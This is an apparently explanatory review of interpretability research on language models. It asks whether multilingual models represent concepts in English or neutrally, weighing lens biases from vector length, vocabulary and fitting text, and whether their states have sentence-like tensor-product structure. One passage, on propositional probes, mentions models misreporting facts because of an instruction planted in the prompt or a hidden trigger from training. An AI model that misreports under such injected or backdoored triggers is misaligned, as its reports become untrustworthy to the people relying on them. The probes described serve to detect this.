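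The results for grammar are harder to explain this way. English marks gender in pronouns such as "he" and "she" but has no masculine and feminine nouns like those of French, so a gender feature shared by 15 languages is unlikely to be just a piece of English grammar. The overlap between languages was also about as large in Llama-3 as in Aya-23, despite their different training data. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the common medium inside these models "may not be English words per se, but rather concepts". They add that in a model trained mainly on English, these concepts are probably still biased towards the way English handles them.

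Evidence also comes from models in which English is not dominant. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* compares the hidden states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, the states for translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, even in BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant training language. Applying the logit lens to BLOOM's middle layers mostly produced symbols with no clear meaning, so a model can have a shared space that doesn't resemble English. In Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English.

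A more direct test would use the Italian and Russian words for blue. Both languages have separate basic words for light blue (*azzurro*, *goluboy*) and darker blue (*blu*, *siniy*), whereas English speakers often call both "blue". Researchers could copy the model's internal state for *azzurro* into a prompt that asks for a Russian word. If the model reliably answered *goluboy* and not *siniy*, the state must have carried more information than the English word "blue".

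## Whether the English lies in the model or in the reading method

A lens computes its scores from the model's state and from the vectors for the words in its vocabulary, so the English words it finds in a model's middle layers could come from either. Researchers often treat these words as a fact about the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), for example, says lenses have shown that multilingual models pass through "an English-like latent space" before they produce the target language.

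### How a neutral state can produce an English word

Suppose a state has only two entries. The first is for the concept "flower" and the second is for language, with positive numbers for English and negative numbers for French. The word vectors, or rows of W_U, are

flower = (1.2, 0.3)
fleur = (1.0, −0.3)

A word's score is 10 times the dot product of its vector with the state. For the state (1, 0), which contains the concept but no information about language, the scores are 12 for *flower* and 10 for *fleur*. Softmax converts this difference of 2 into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent, for *flower*. If later layers change the state to (1, −1), the scores become 9 and 13, and *fleur* gets about 98 per cent. Someone reading the two layers would see *flower* and then *fleur*, as if the model had translated an English word into French, although the state never contained any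 English.

The two words are equally likely only when the language entry is −⅓. So even a state of (1, −0.2), which leans slightly towards French, gives *flower* a probability of 69 per cent.

The example proves that an English readout doesn't imply an English state. It doesn't show that real models work like this, because it uses invented numbers that give *flower* the larger concept entry. An English state such as (1, 1) would also produce *flower*, with a probability above 99 per cent. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know whether real word vectors favour English, and what happens to the readout when they correct for any such bias.

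### Sources of bias in the vocabulary

Nanda, in Dehaene and colleagues, expects the English word and the foreign word for the same thing to have similar vectors that differ mainly in a part that encodes the language. He also suspects that English vectors are slightly longer, perhaps because English tokens are more common. If so, reading only the top few words would favour English. He still concludes that, on balance, the evidence points to English as the default.

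Vector length matters because a word's score is the length of the state, times the length of the word's vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer vector makes positive scores higher and negative scores lower, so words with long vectors appear more often at both ends of the ranking. A researcher who looks only at the top will miss the low scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve around zero and English vectors are 20 per cent longer than French ones. If one French word in 740 passes a cut-off by chance, about one English word in 160 will pass it.

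Schut and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring word at each layer and position, so a state that barely favoured English would look the same as one that strongly favoured it. Trinley and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. They also applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, but this could hide a language with a weak presence.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether English vectors are longer. In *Language Confusion Gate*, they measured vector lengths in five models to find out why models sometimes switch to the wrong language. The table shows the share of tokens in each group of scripts whose vectors were among the longest 5 per cent in the whole vocabulary. If vector length were unrelated to script, every figure would be about 5 per cent.

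| Model | Chinese and Japanese | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Vector length could therefore favour English over Hebrew or Thai in all five models. It could also favour English over Chinese in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and much less so in Llama, but in Qwen3-8B it would favour Chinese. These figures can't be used to compare English with French, because the two use the same script, and they cover only the longest vectors.

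It is also unclear whether common words have longer vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that early in the training of OLMo-1B, a small model, vector length increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased for the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens a model is less likely to produce tend to have longer vectors, which is the opposite of what Nanda's suggestion requires.

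The model's vocabulary is a separate source of bias. Of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, 62 per cent are in Latin script, 18 per cent are Chinese or Japanese, and 13 per cent are in other scripts. A concept with a whole-word token in English but only fragments in Estonian is more likely to appear in English. Even an uninformative state can look Latin if the vocabulary has many Latin-script tokens. When Gemma-3-4B translated from English into Norwegian, the logit lens gave Latin-script tokens about half of the probability throughout the first 15 layers, where Qian and Scherrer's patches had almost no effect on the output. That share probably reflects the vocabulary, so later changes are more informative than the starting level.

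A model's vocabulary can also make it seem to think in Chinese. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B as it read English. Where the text was ambiguous, such as at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Qwen has a single token for this phrase in Chinese, while English needs several words. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for these tokens, Qwen became less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay. For example, it then answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of the health benefits of eggs. The result is preliminary and comes from six hand-picked prompts, but it suggests that Qwen has the concept and that the vocabulary determines the language in which the lens shows it. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies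 have the same concept but no single token that would reveal it.

Some tokens also belong to more than one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study of Japanese, reports only whether tokens were English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. When the researchers looked through the tokens by hand, they found many Chinese ones in two of the three models.

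### How the choice of lens affects the language

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end by scoring words with W_U. They differ in what they do to the state first:

| Lens | Change to the state before scoring | Main risk when judging language |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None, apart from normalisation | Unreliable in early layers, where vocabulary biases may dominate |
| Tuned lens | An adjustment trained to match the model's final prediction | Makes states look as if they are in the output language |
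| Jacobian lens | Multiplication by the average effect of such states on present and later output | Favours the language of the text used to measure that effect |

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens on a Chinese prompt that asks for the opposite of "small". The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer, 大. The Jacobian lens also showed the word "Chinese" one layer earlier. The tuned lens skipped to the Chinese answer, and "big" appeared only lower in its ranking at some layers.

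In six sets of prompts, the Jacobian lens was the best at finding concepts that the model needed but had not read and was not about to write. It substantially outperformed the logit lens on the multilingual set. These results show that the lens is useful, but they can't settle whether the English lies in the model or in the reading method. If the target words are in English, a lens may find more of them because it reads the model's state better or because it is more likely to produce English.

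He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found serious cause for concern that the English may come from the reading method. They fitted lenses to text in different languages and applied them to the same states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Lenses fitted to different samples of the same language gave different top tokens at that layer in at most 10 per cent of cases. In Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens differed in up to 87 per cent of cases between English and German Jacobian lenses, and in up to 94 per cent between English and Chinese lenses that used a form of linear regression.

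The two-entry example shows how this could happen. In English text, more of the concept "flower" makes English words more likely, so the average effect of the concept includes some English. An English Jacobian lens might therefore turn the neutral state (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) before scoring it, while a French one might turn it into (1, −0.5). The English lens would then give *flower* 99 per cent, and the French lens would give *fleur* 73 per cent.

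He and colleagues also examined whether lenses that produced different words were responding to the same content. Like Brinkmann and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, but they used it to break down word vectors instead of states. This splits a word's score into a contribution from each feature in its vector, plus a remainder. For instance, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" about 20 points above "insect", and the features that contribute most to this difference are related to software faults. Translations can share features even though they have separate vectors.

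At one layer of Ministral, the same feature contributed most to the top words of the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses in up to 78 per cent of prompts. For the English and German lenses in Qwen, the figure was 81 per cent. Two lenses can therefore respond to largely the same content and express it in different languages. However, the features come from the word vectors, and He and colleagues trained them partly on states from English text. The result therefore supports shared content but does not prove that the state itself is language-neutral.

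Anthropic fitted its lens to 1,000 passages that resembled a model's training data. If most of them were in English, the lens's readouts would probably look more English than those of a lens fitted to Chinese. Anthropic tried other selections of text and found no meaningful improvement, but the examples it gives vary which positions in a text are included, not the language.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

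Most of the more informative tests change something and look at the effect:

| Test | If the state is English | If the state is neutral and the method adds English |
|---|---|---|
| Give all word vectors the same length | English stays far ahead | Much of the English lead may disappear |
| Remove the language part of the state | The readout becomes less English | Little changes |
| Fit the lens to another language | English words persist | The readout follows the language of the text |
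| Swap two words in English, then their equivalents in another language | The English swap has more effect | Both swaps have a similar effect |
| Study the model's behaviour without a lens | The model confuses meanings that share an English word | It keeps those meanings apart |

In the example, dividing each word vector by its length reduces the neutral state's probability for *flower* from 88 to 53 per cent, while the English state (1, 1) stays above 99 per cent. Zhang and colleagues applied this correction to the final scores of Qwen3-8B at a point where it was about to switch to the wrong language. The high-ranking words from the wrong language dropped out of the top ten. The researchers caution that length explains only some of these errors. For example, it can't explain why models mix English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors. The correction might also have a different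 effect in the middle layers, where Wendler and colleagues found *flower*.

Removing the language entry from the English state (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), which still gives *flower* a probability of 88 per cent. A researcher would therefore need to measure how far the probability falls, not just check which word ranks first, and should also correct for vector length.

Finding the right direction to remove is harder. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the Jacobian lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The vector for a language's name evidently doesn't keep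 the model writing in that language, so removing it would be a poor test.

Dumas and colleagues came closer by averaging a concept's states over several languages, but averaging would not remove an English word that all the states shared.

**Swapping equivalent words.** Anthropic also intervened on the Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small". When it swapped the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). Anthropic took this as a sign that the model "thinks in English" in some sense. The swap shows that the model uses whatever these vectors represent, which need not be English.

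To see why, suppose the state has one entry for "flower", one for "tree" and one for language. The vectors for the English words are (1.2, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1.2, 0.3), and those for the French words are (1, 0, −0.3) and (0, 1, −0.3). The swap measures how much of each vector the state contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The language entry is the same for both words in each pair, so it cancels out, and swapping either pair turns the neutral state (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0). Researchers can therefore conclude little from a successful English swap until they compare it with the same swap in another language.

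Nanda's group made this comparison in its replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted a Jacobian lens to 25 passages of 128 tokens and wrote new prompts suited to the model's abilities. They measured how highly the lens ranked the English word for an intermediate concept, and how much swapping that word raised the probability of the answer that would be correct after the swap. As baselines, they read or swapped the Chinese word for the concept, did the same with the final answer, and used the logit lens for the English word.

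Nanda counts the multilingual test as a successful replication, for both reading and swapping. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions that required two facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that Qwen used the intermediate step.

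If the English words did better than the Chinese ones, vector length is unlikely to be the reason, at least if Qwen 3.6 resembles Qwen3-8B, where Chinese and Japanese tokens are more likely to have very long vectors. A more plausible explanation is the text used to fit the lens, which came mainly from the Pile, a largely English collection. He et al. found large differences between lenses for a closely related Qwen model, and a lens fitted to Chinese text might have favoured the Chinese words. Nanda expects Chinese models to represent things in a mixture of Chinese and English.

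Activation patching copies states without turning them into words, so the biases of a lens don't affect it. Qian and Scherrer also used the logit lens on the same prompts as their patches, which makes the two methods easy to compare. When Gemma-3-4B translated from English into Norwegian, the probability of function words found only in English rose from 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by the end. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5 to 10 per cent until layer 23, jumped to 38 per cent at layer 24 and ended at 97 per cent. The patches began to switch the output to English, and then to other languages, at largely the same layers.

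So the early English in Gemma is not just a product of the lens. But both examples involve translation from English, which could explain some of the English function words. The agreement also doesn't show that the state contains English, because the logit lens uses the model's own last step. If later layers left the neutral state (1, 0) unchanged, the model itself would write *flower* 88 per cent of the time. A bias towards English in W_U can therefore make English the default in a model's behaviour as well as in its readouts, even if its concepts are neutral. This would fit the finding that features for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

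The test with the two meanings of "bat" avoids this problem. A bias in W_U could make a model answer in English, but it would not make the model confuse *chauve-souris* with *batte* when translating into Chinese.

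## Whether internal representations have sentence structure

A model could use the same concept of a dog in every language and still represent a sentence as an unordered collection of concepts. That would be enough for some tasks. To find the opposite of "small", Claude needs only the concepts "small" and "opposite", which fit together in only one way. But "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts and describe different events, so an unordered collection could not distinguish them.

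Much interpretability work treats a state as a sum of concept vectors:

h(dog bites man) = dog + bites + man = h(man bites dog)

Adding concept vectors discards their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same sum, and no probe, lens or next layer of the model could recover who bit whom from it. The same is true of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Language models do distinguish such sentences, so their states must contain more than a list of active concepts.

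A neural network could have a separate vector for each combination of word and role, such as "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten". But it would need a huge number of vectors to cover every combination, and nothing about these two would show that both involve dogs.

### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution in the late 1980s. It has one vector for each filler (dog, man) and one for each role (biter, bitten), and it combines them by multiplication. Take these invented vectors:

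dog = (2, 1), man = (1, 3)
biter = (1, 1), bitten = (1, −1)

The outer product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. The result is a small matrix, in which a semicolon here marks the start of the second row:

dog ⊗ biter = [2, 2; 1, 1]
man ⊗ bitten = [1, −1; 3, −3]

The sum of these products represents the whole event. Reversing the roles gives a different sum:

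dog bites man = [3, 1; 4, −2]
man bites dog = [3, −1; 4, 2]

Multiplying the matrix by (½, ½) recovers the biter. This vector has a dot product of 1 with "biter" and 0 with "bitten", so the multiplication keeps the biter's filler and cancels the other. The first matrix gives (2, 1), the dog, and the second gives (1, 3), the man. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

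The first column is dog + man = (3, 4) in both matrices. A method that detected only this column would correctly identify a dog and a man but miss the difference between the two events.

A model's state is a vector, not a matrix, so researchers write the entries in a row and apply a linear transformation:

h = W · (filler_1 ⊗ role_1 + filler_2 ⊗ role_2 + …) + b

After this step, individual entries of h need not represent anything recognisable, but later layers can still undo the transformation and recover the fillers.

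Smolensky described how a network could represent structure using tensor products, but in 1990 he thought learning methods were still too weak for networks to acquire linguistic representations by themselves. Whether today's models have learned something like tensor products is an empirical question.

### Tags that tie words together

Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a related mechanism in the larger models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Suppose a text reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." On their account, the states at the words are roughly

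Greg + tag 1, nurse + tag 1, Laura + tag 2, physicist + tag 2

Binding ID vectors are tags that link each person to an attribute in the model's internal representations. Exchanging the tags changes which attribute the model assigns to which person.

Addition is enough here because each word has its own position in the text. If the model added all four states into one vector, the pairing would be lost, because the sum would be the same if Greg were the physicist. A shared tag also indicates only that two things belong together, so it can link a dog to a man without showing which one bit the other.

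Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used this mechanism to build propositional probes, which turn a model's states into simple logical statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The probes first identify names, occupations and other items, then match them by comparing the part of each state that contains the tag. Trained on simple English templates, the probes also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations. In some tests, they recovered what the text said even when the model misreported it because of an instruction planted in the prompt, a hidden trigger from training or a gender stereotype.

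The transfer to Spanish suggests that the tags are not specific to English. But the probe supplies part of the structure, because it treats any link between a name and an occupation as WorksAs. The result is therefore much better evidence that the model records which items belong together than that it represents how they are related.

### Fitting the formula to real models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested the full tensor product formula on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student". They combined 77 occupations and five verbs in every possible way to make 29,645 sentences. For each model, they fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a transformation W to reproduce the model's states as closely as possible, then tested the formula on held-out sentences.

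Three of the models were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The other three were language models. For these, the researchers used the last layer's state at the full stop, since by then the model has processed the whole sentence. The table shows how much of the variation between sentences the formula explained.

| Model | Type | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
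| ModernBERT | Embedding | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 92% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 71% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 64% |

The sentences differ in only three words, so the remaining variation in the language models must come from an imperfect fit or from the effects of particular word combinations. For example, a sentence about a teacher helping a student might suggest a school in a way that neither word does in its role alone.

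The high scores also don't show whether the model builds "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" from shared parts or has a separate concept for each. With 82 words and three roles, the formula was flexible enough to give every word–role pair its own unrelated vector, so it would fit either kind of model equally well.

To separate these possibilities, Zhang and McCoy repeated the fit on the embedding models, leaving out all sentences with certain nouns as subjects, such as "professor", or certain others as objects, such as "engineer". They then tested the formula on the omitted sentences. It explained 95 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 97 per cent for combinations included in the fit. If "professor as subject" and "professor as object" had separate, unrelated vectors, the formula would have had no way to predict one from the other. In these models, then, a noun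 seems to contribute much the same thing as subject and as object, with its role modifying that contribution in a regular way.

The formula can also replace activation patching. To change "actor" to "linguist" in the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", Zhang and McCoy calculated the edit from their filler and role vectors instead of copying a state from a second run. In all three language models, the effects of the calculated and copied states had a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions. This confirms that the formula describes something the models use. But every edit replaced one subject with another, so a separate vector for each word–role pair could also explain the results.

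### Longer sentences

In the companion paper, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They also began with the state at the full stop, but measured success more strictly. They trained a second network to reconstruct the sentence word for word from this state, then gave that network the formula's approximation of the state instead.

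For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction was perfect from both the models' own states and the approximations. Lists of three to five nouns were somewhat harder. The hardest set included passives, subordinate clauses and relative clauses, as in "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". On this set, the second network typically reconstructed more than half of the sentences exactly.

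Surprisingly, the second network did better on these sentences with the formula's approximations than with the real states. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96 per cent with the approximations and 71 per cent with the real states. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's states have tensor product structure with some noise, which the formula removes. That is plausible, since the second network had learned only from real states and must have picked up the structure there. This shows that a network can be trained to use the structure, but not that GPT-OSS itself uses it when drawing on its states at full stops.

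The researchers also limited the complexity of the sentences. For instance, no relative clause contained another, so the experiment provides little evidence about the unlimited nesting at issue in Fodor's argument from productivity.

### Moving a word from one role to another

To test whether a language model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced the states for the whole input with approximations from the formula, keeping the original states only for the fixed parts of the prompt. With the best choice of roles, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as before. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

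They then edited parts of the structure. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the product for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The table shows how often such edits worked.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
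| Replace a number in a calculation | 98% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 98% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in code | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 96% |

Across 31 types of edit, the average was 90 per cent. These results are the best evidence so far that a language model uses structured representations, because the edits changed the arrangement of the words but not the words themselves. Moving a relative clause can also require one of its verbs to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS made that change.

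In these edits, changing the states at a word's own position was usually enough to replace the word, but moving a word to a different role also required changing the states at later positions. A researcher who examined one position at a time could therefore identify the words but miss much of the sentence's structure.

Researchers made these edits to a formula whose roles they had chosen in advance. A formula with more detailed roles can also fit a model that uses simpler ones, so success doesn't prove that the model draws every distinction in the formula. It also doesn't show that the model multiplies fillers by roles, because other proposed schemes for representing structure in vectors are special cases of the same formula, and the experiments can't show which of them a model uses.

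### New combinations

The edits don't show whether GPT-OSS builds "polite, modifying the subject" from parts, so McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula with some word–role pairs left out. For comparison, they calculated the best possible score for a model with an unrelated vector for every pair. If a sentence contains three left-out pairs, such a model can place the other words correctly but has to guess among the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements of the remaining three, so it would be right one time in six.

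The formula did substantially better than this for the full stops in all seven language models. It also did so for GPT-OSS on five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic. Most of the representations therefore seem to combine words and roles systematically, although GPT-OSS might treat numbers in particular positions more like separate items.

However, the researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula. The models had already seen the words in many positions during training, so this doesn't test whether a model can use a word in a role where it has never encountered it. Neural networks have a poor record at that. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

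McCoy and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true if a network develops systematic representations only for combinations that training has shaped. They compare this to older systems that learned one vector per word, in which *king* − *man* + *woman* was close to *queen*. If *queen* had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. If so, a network's representations could look compositional without enabling it to understand new combinations, the ability Fodor's theory was meant to explain.

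### Word order, grammar and meaning

A role can be a place in the word order ("second word"), a grammatical function ("subject") or a part in an event ("biter"). In "The dog bit the man", the dog has all three roles. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the second word and the subject, but the dog is still the biter. A Mentalese sentence would use event roles, and would be the same for both sentences.

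At the full stops, roles based on word order fitted best. Roles that counted a word's position from both ends of the sentence worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the second network to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. Such representations are structured like sentences, but they are also tied to a particular language. Translating an English sentence into Japanese would move the verb from between the subject and object to the end, which would change the roles even if every concept stayed the same.

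In the six tasks, however, roles suited to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", worked better than word order for GPT-OSS. In two of the three rewriting tasks, edits that followed grammar succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. So the model does represent grammatical structure when a task requires it, or at least when a prompt asks it to change a sentence's grammar.

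But grammatical roles are not the same as roles in an event. The sentence experiments were in English, and their role schemes don't separate being the subject from being the one who acts. A better test of meaning would compare active and passive sentences that describe the same event, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog." If the dog's role vector were the same in both, and in a Japanese translation, that would be evidence for a Mentalese-like structure. The code task comes somewhat closer to testing meaning, because its roles include being the second letter in the list assigned to a particular variable.

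### Klein's argument that transformers are at best linear

The philosopher Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers lack the kind of format that human language requires. He distinguishes three families of format:

- A sublinear format has no order. In a set of words, "dog" and "man" are both present, and neither comes first.
- A linear format has a single order, like a list.
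- A supralinear format has more structure than a list, as a graph does. A sentence's grammatical tree would belong here.

Klein distinguishes formats by the operations they allow and by what stays the same under those operations. For example, adding "dog" to a set that already contains it changes nothing, while adding it to a list always produces a new list. A picture of a tree may contain the same information as a tree, but it has the same format only if a system can perform the right operations on it. Klein therefore accepts that language models represent facts about grammar but denies that their states have a grammatical format.

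Klein holds that human language processing is supralinear, partly because Noam Chomsky argued in 1956 that simple chains of words can't account for syntax. Klein's argument that transformers are at best linear is based mainly on invariants, the properties that the architecture preserves as it transforms the residual stream.

Klein uses automata theory to explain how such a system could still write so well. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states, which can record, for example, whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that a transformer can reach the same result with far fewer layers than the automaton has steps. Klein suggests that language models have learned to emulate automata that produce text, and so use language by very different means from people.

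Klein discusses very simple language models, with examples from OpenAI's first GPT. He calls the paper a draft he is not entirely happy with, but he stands by its general argument. The results for full stops fit his view well, since word order explained them better than grammar did. The edits to GPT-OSS are harder to reconcile with it, because moving a relative clause and getting the right verb form looks like an operation on grammatical structure, not just a way of reading information about it.

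Klein could still reply that the structure is shallow. A set of labelled items, such as "subject: dog, object: man", resembles what programmers call a dictionary, which he classes as sublinear. McCoy and colleagues also gave each complex role a single label instead of building it from simpler roles. Their results show that GPT-OSS distinguishes a modifier of the subject from a modifier of the object, but not that it can nest such structures indefinitely. In practice people can't nest them indefinitely either, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the limits come from memory or from the format of the representations.

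### Quantities on a curve

Some representations don't look like sentences or words. When a text has lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has read in the current line to predict the next line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the model's states. Nearby counts have similar vectors, and the state moves along the curve as the line gets longer. Attention then transforms the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width.

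In this arrangement, a vector for 42 works more like a position on a ruler. Nothing in it corresponds to the digits of "42", and it has no separate parts that recur in other numbers. According to the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the count normally stays outside the J-space, the part of the model's activity that the Jacobian lens expresses in words, and enters it only when a task requires the model to use the count explicitly. The same information can therefore be available in a form close to words in one task and only as a position on a curve in another.

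Other curves correspond more closely to words. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles. Each point on the circle of days has a name, but the circle also represents that Sunday is next to Monday, which seven separate symbols would not.

Curves are evidence against the view that all of a model's representations are sentence-like, but few people hold that view. Curves are compatible with tensor products, because the filler of a role can be a continuous quantity. For example, a state might represent "length of this line" as a role and a point on the curve as its filler. McCoy and colleagues note that the mathematics allows this, but they tested only discrete fillers (words, letters and numbers).

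Simple probes can also make a structured representation look unstructured. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to reverse lists of six numbers. One type of network reversed the lists perfectly, but a linear probe of its internal state identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time. When they replaced that state with a tensor product approximation, the network still produced the whole reversed list more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The state therefore encoded the numbers and their structure, but in a form that the linear probe could not fully decode.

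### Continuous vectors that imitate symbols

Dehaene and Naccache see signs of symbols in the J-space. Its activations are "spiky", meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Most concepts are nearly inactive at any moment, and a few are strongly active. They write that one would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they connect it to their view that humans evolved a nearly symbolic language of thought. When Claude reads something ambiguous, the J-space also moves quickly to one interpretation in the later layers, as a system that chooses between symbols might.

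This is reasonable evidence of discreteness but weak evidence of sentence structure. An unordered collection with DOG, BITES and MAN fully on and everything else off would be just as spiky. To support a language of thought, the spikes would also have to differ systematically between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Dehaene and Naccache present the parallel as something to explore further.

### The six properties

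The table compares these findings with the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect of a language of thought.

| Property | Evidence in trained models | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Edits can move an adjective or a clause and leave the rest of the sentence intact | Good, for simple sentences |
| Role–filler independence | The formula predicts words in roles that it was not fitted to | Good, with arithmetic as an exception |
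| Predicate–argument structure | States distinguish subject, verb and object, and propositional probes recover simple statements | Partial |
| Logical operators | GPT-OSS can solve syllogisms from tensor product approximations | Weak |
| Inferential promiscuity | An edit to the input changes the result of a calculation or a piece of code | Partial |
| Abstract content | Concepts transfer between languages, and sometimes between words and pictures | Good |

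The evidence for role–filler independence also gives a practical answer to Attah and Machery's question of when two vectors count as the same symbol. The states for "dog" as subject and "dog" as object can be dissimilar and still count as the same symbol, as long as one filler vector, combined with different role vectors in a regular way, predicts both closely enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

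Predicate–argument structure rates lower because the formula represents the verb as a filler, like the subject and object, and doesn't show that BITES applies to the other two to make a claim that could be true or false. The evidence for inferential promiscuity is limited because researchers tested each edit within a single task. A stronger test would be to change who bit whom once and then ask several different questions that depend on it.

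The biggest gap in the evidence concerns logical operators. GPT-OSS solved only 76 per cent of the syllogisms with its own states, and fitting a formula to premises that contain "all", "some" and "no" doesn't show that "no" makes the same contribution in every sentence. Researchers could extract a vector for "not" from sentences about dogs and test whether it reverses claims about prime numbers, as it should if Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right that the six properties cluster.

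McCoy and colleagues think their results escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, the claim that a network either merely implements a symbol system or fails to explain systematic thought. They think networks approximate symbol systems but don't fully become them, which would explain edits that work 90 per cent of the time. They suggest that being inexact might even be useful, because much of natural language is irregular and depends on context.

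One of their experiments supports Fodor and Pylyshyn on a narrower point, that the architecture allows sentence-like structure but doesn't guarantee it. Small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters developed states that tensor products approximated almost perfectly and an unordered collection of letters approximated poorly. When the researchers trained the same kinds of network to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, an unordered collection approximated their states reasonably well. Whether a model has sentence-like structure therefore depends on what its training requires.

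## How training shapes the shared space and how neutral it is

Training also affects how much a model's concepts depend on one language. A model could begin with separate concepts for each language and merge them later, or share concepts across languages almost from the start. The mix of languages in the training text could also pull the shared concepts towards English, Japanese or Chinese.

### When shared concepts appear

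To find out when sharing begins, Körner and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on 26 checkpoints, copies of EuroLLM-1.7B saved at successive points in its training. For most language pairs, patching in a concept averaged over other languages worked about as well as normal translation, or better, throughout training. Normal translation was easy to match at the earliest checkpoints, because the model often copied words instead of translating them.

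EuroLLM shows no sign of having first learned its concepts in English and only later connected other languages to them. If it had, states from English prompts should have worked better than the averages early in training. The researchers tested this using states from prompts that only required the model to copy an English word. These states did work best at first when the output was in English, but when it was in Chinese or Russian, the averages, which contained no English, did as well or better. A very short English-only stage could still have ended before the first checkpoint, at about 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens.

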